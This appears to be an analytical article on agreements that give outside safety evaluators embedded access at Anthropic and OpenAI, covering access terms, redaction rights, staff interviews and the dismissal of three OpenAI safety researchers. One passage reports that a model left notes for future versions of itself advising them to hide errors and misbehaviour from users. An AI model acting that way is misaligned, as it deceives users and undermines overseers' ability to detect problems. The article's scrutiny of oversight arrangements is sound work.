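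The exercise shows that outsiders can have deep access under tight security. It also shows why publication needs separate terms. The researchers evidently saw enough to find serious flaws, but an outsider reading the summary can't judge how many others they found.

### The embedded agreements

When Anthropic announced its work with Accenture in September, it described embedded evaluators as people who could observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release, speak directly to employees and verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments. It said no standards yet existed for what these evaluators should see or how they should report. The terms with METR, announced on 15 October, were much more specific. OpenAI followed with four agreements on 16 November.

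| Agreement | Team and duration | Scope | Staff and internal messages | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Accenture | Led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business; investment planned over five years | Model tests, alignment, safeguards | Employee-like access as the aim; details unsettled in September | No reporting standard in September |
| Anthropic and METR | Six people | Risks, incidents and practices | Staff may share information as they would with colleagues; internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk teams | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly |
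| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Approved staff; no Slack | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| OpenAI and METR | First of two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Records from the run; no Slack | Publication after OpenAI's redactions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Researchers who can explain the tests; no Slack | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI may redact; no results on internal-only models |
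| OpenAI and Goodfire | Embedded interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; no Slack | Goodfire will publish findings as work proceeds |

METR has the broadest access of any outsider at Anthropic. Anthropic's staff may speak to METR's team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic also encourages these conversations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The company can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

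These terms took some negotiating. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, though Anthropic later became more open. The day before the agreement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and let evaluators disclose limits on their access.

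METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the top two tiers can publish without Anthropic's approval, though those in the middle tier receive less information. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report. Requiring approval is easier to defend in biology, where a careless sentence could help an attacker. But a general right of approval would also let Anthropic block unwelcome conclusions, and a right to remove only hazardous information would protect the public equally well. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

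At OpenAI, Apollo will examine four claims: that training didn't give models an incentive for subversion, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes for future versions of itself during training, advising them to hide errors and misbehaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator who saw only the finished model might have missed those notes. Apollo will get training code and data and records of the rewards models received, and it will be able to question checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold material that is technically infeasible to share, poses a security risk or contains intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

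METR's assessment covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR proposed a broader survey of misalignment.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the pilot in unusual detail. It says Transluce staff will work on site from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can see raw chains of thought, many transcripts from earlier tests, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI must approve each member of the team. Transluce can ask for more access, and it will report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that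 affected its conclusions.

The assessments under OpenAI's agreements mainly cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and none focuses on dangerous capabilities. Apollo could correctly report that OpenAI's models had never tried to escape oversight, even if one of them could help a novice make a pathogen on request. The assessments still matter indirectly for early warning, because a model that deceives its developers could also hide an ability during a biology or cyber test. But good results from all four assessors would not show that a model was below OpenAI's High threshold in biology.

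### The argument over employee-level access

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Many researchers think the November agreements fall far short of that, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the four assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said that interviews with staff help evaluators find their blind spots.

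Apollo can't talk to OpenAI's employees as freely as an ordinary colleague could. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The confirmation requirement has a sensible purpose, since employees can be mistaken and gossip is poor evidence. But when Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI learns what an employee has revealed, so an employee with an embarrassing story may prefer to keep quiet.

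OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Each team may have the deep access it needs for its own question, but that doesn't resolve the complaint about the pledge, because an employee can notice a problem outside the question she was hired to work on.

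The assessors don't claim to have the access Altman promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo thinks independent assessment requires employee-level access, including to records that a developer might want to hide, but calls the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of partners but says they don't fulfil the pledge, which seems the fairest reading of the terms.

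Any company would find it hard to give outsiders access to its Slack, because messages can contain customer information, personal matters and legal advice. According to ITPro, California was suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents at about the time of the announcement. A company being sued has a legal reason to limit who reads its staff's messages, but it could still let evaluators search selected channels, such as those where staff discuss incidents or decide on releases.

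Another problem with full access is the volume of material. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". A team with an employee's access receives as many documents as an employee does and must still design its own tests. In his experience of security audits, two auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach and leave the rest unexamined. This is an argument for larger teams rather than narrower access, since a small team with broad access can at least choose where to spend its time.

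### Three dismissals at OpenAI

What staff may tell outsiders was also at issue when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in October. They all worked on safety or alignment, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, without telling him what he had disclosed or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the true reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to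 imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email, using access that she had once needed for her work and that the IT department had never removed.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once and that the problem went beyond work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also released an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The three had urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor models, and the memo expressed strong agreement. METR declined to comment.

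The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. OpenAI has not given details of the alleged violations, possibly for legal reasons. The former employees can describe what the company told them but can't prove its motives. Either way, an employee who deals with an evaluator now has reason to want the rules in writing. Anthropic's published list of forbidden subjects offers some protection, because staff can point to it if a manager later objects to a conversation. OpenAI's list of approved people similarly protects those on it, but it makes an approach by anyone else riskier.

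### Which terms matter most for trusting a finding

How much outsiders need to see depends on what they report. If Transluce finds that one of OpenAI's alignment tests misses an obvious deception, readers can believe it even though Transluce had only six weeks and no access to Slack. But if it finds nothing wrong, readers need to know what it could examine and who chose the material. Limited access therefore weakens reassuring findings the most, and these are also the findings a developer is most likely to quote.

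How the material is chosen probably matters more than the amount. Suppose three of the 100 people who work on a model know about a serious problem. If evaluators interview ten of the 100 at random, they have about a 27% chance of meeting at least one of the three. If the company picks the ten, the chance could be zero, even if it picks them for innocent reasons such as seniority. If all 100 may approach the evaluators privately, only one of the three has to be willing to talk. The same applies to documents and training runs. METR's freedom to set priorities within OpenAI's largest run is valuable, but METR can't use it to discover what happened in a run that OpenAI left out.

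Outside evaluators also need the right to publish an unwelcome conclusion and to say what is missing from it. Redaction is sometimes necessary, and even the best current terms leave readers without important evidence. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions in METR's November report on Anthropic covered the analysis of what might slow further acceleration. METR disclosed that key findings were missing, so readers know to treat its conclusion as expert testimony rather than an argument they can check. Under the terms of OpenAI's summer pilot, readers might not have known that anything had been removed.

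OpenAI's agreement with Transluce offers a partial substitute. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also appeal directly to the committee if it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions. The committee can see whether a redaction hid a serious problem, but the public has to trust the committee to act.

The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is harder to make up for. If Transluce found evidence in an unreleased OpenAI model as important as what METR found in Anthropic's, it could tell the company and the committee. The public would learn of it only if OpenAI chose to disclose it or the same problem appeared in a released model.
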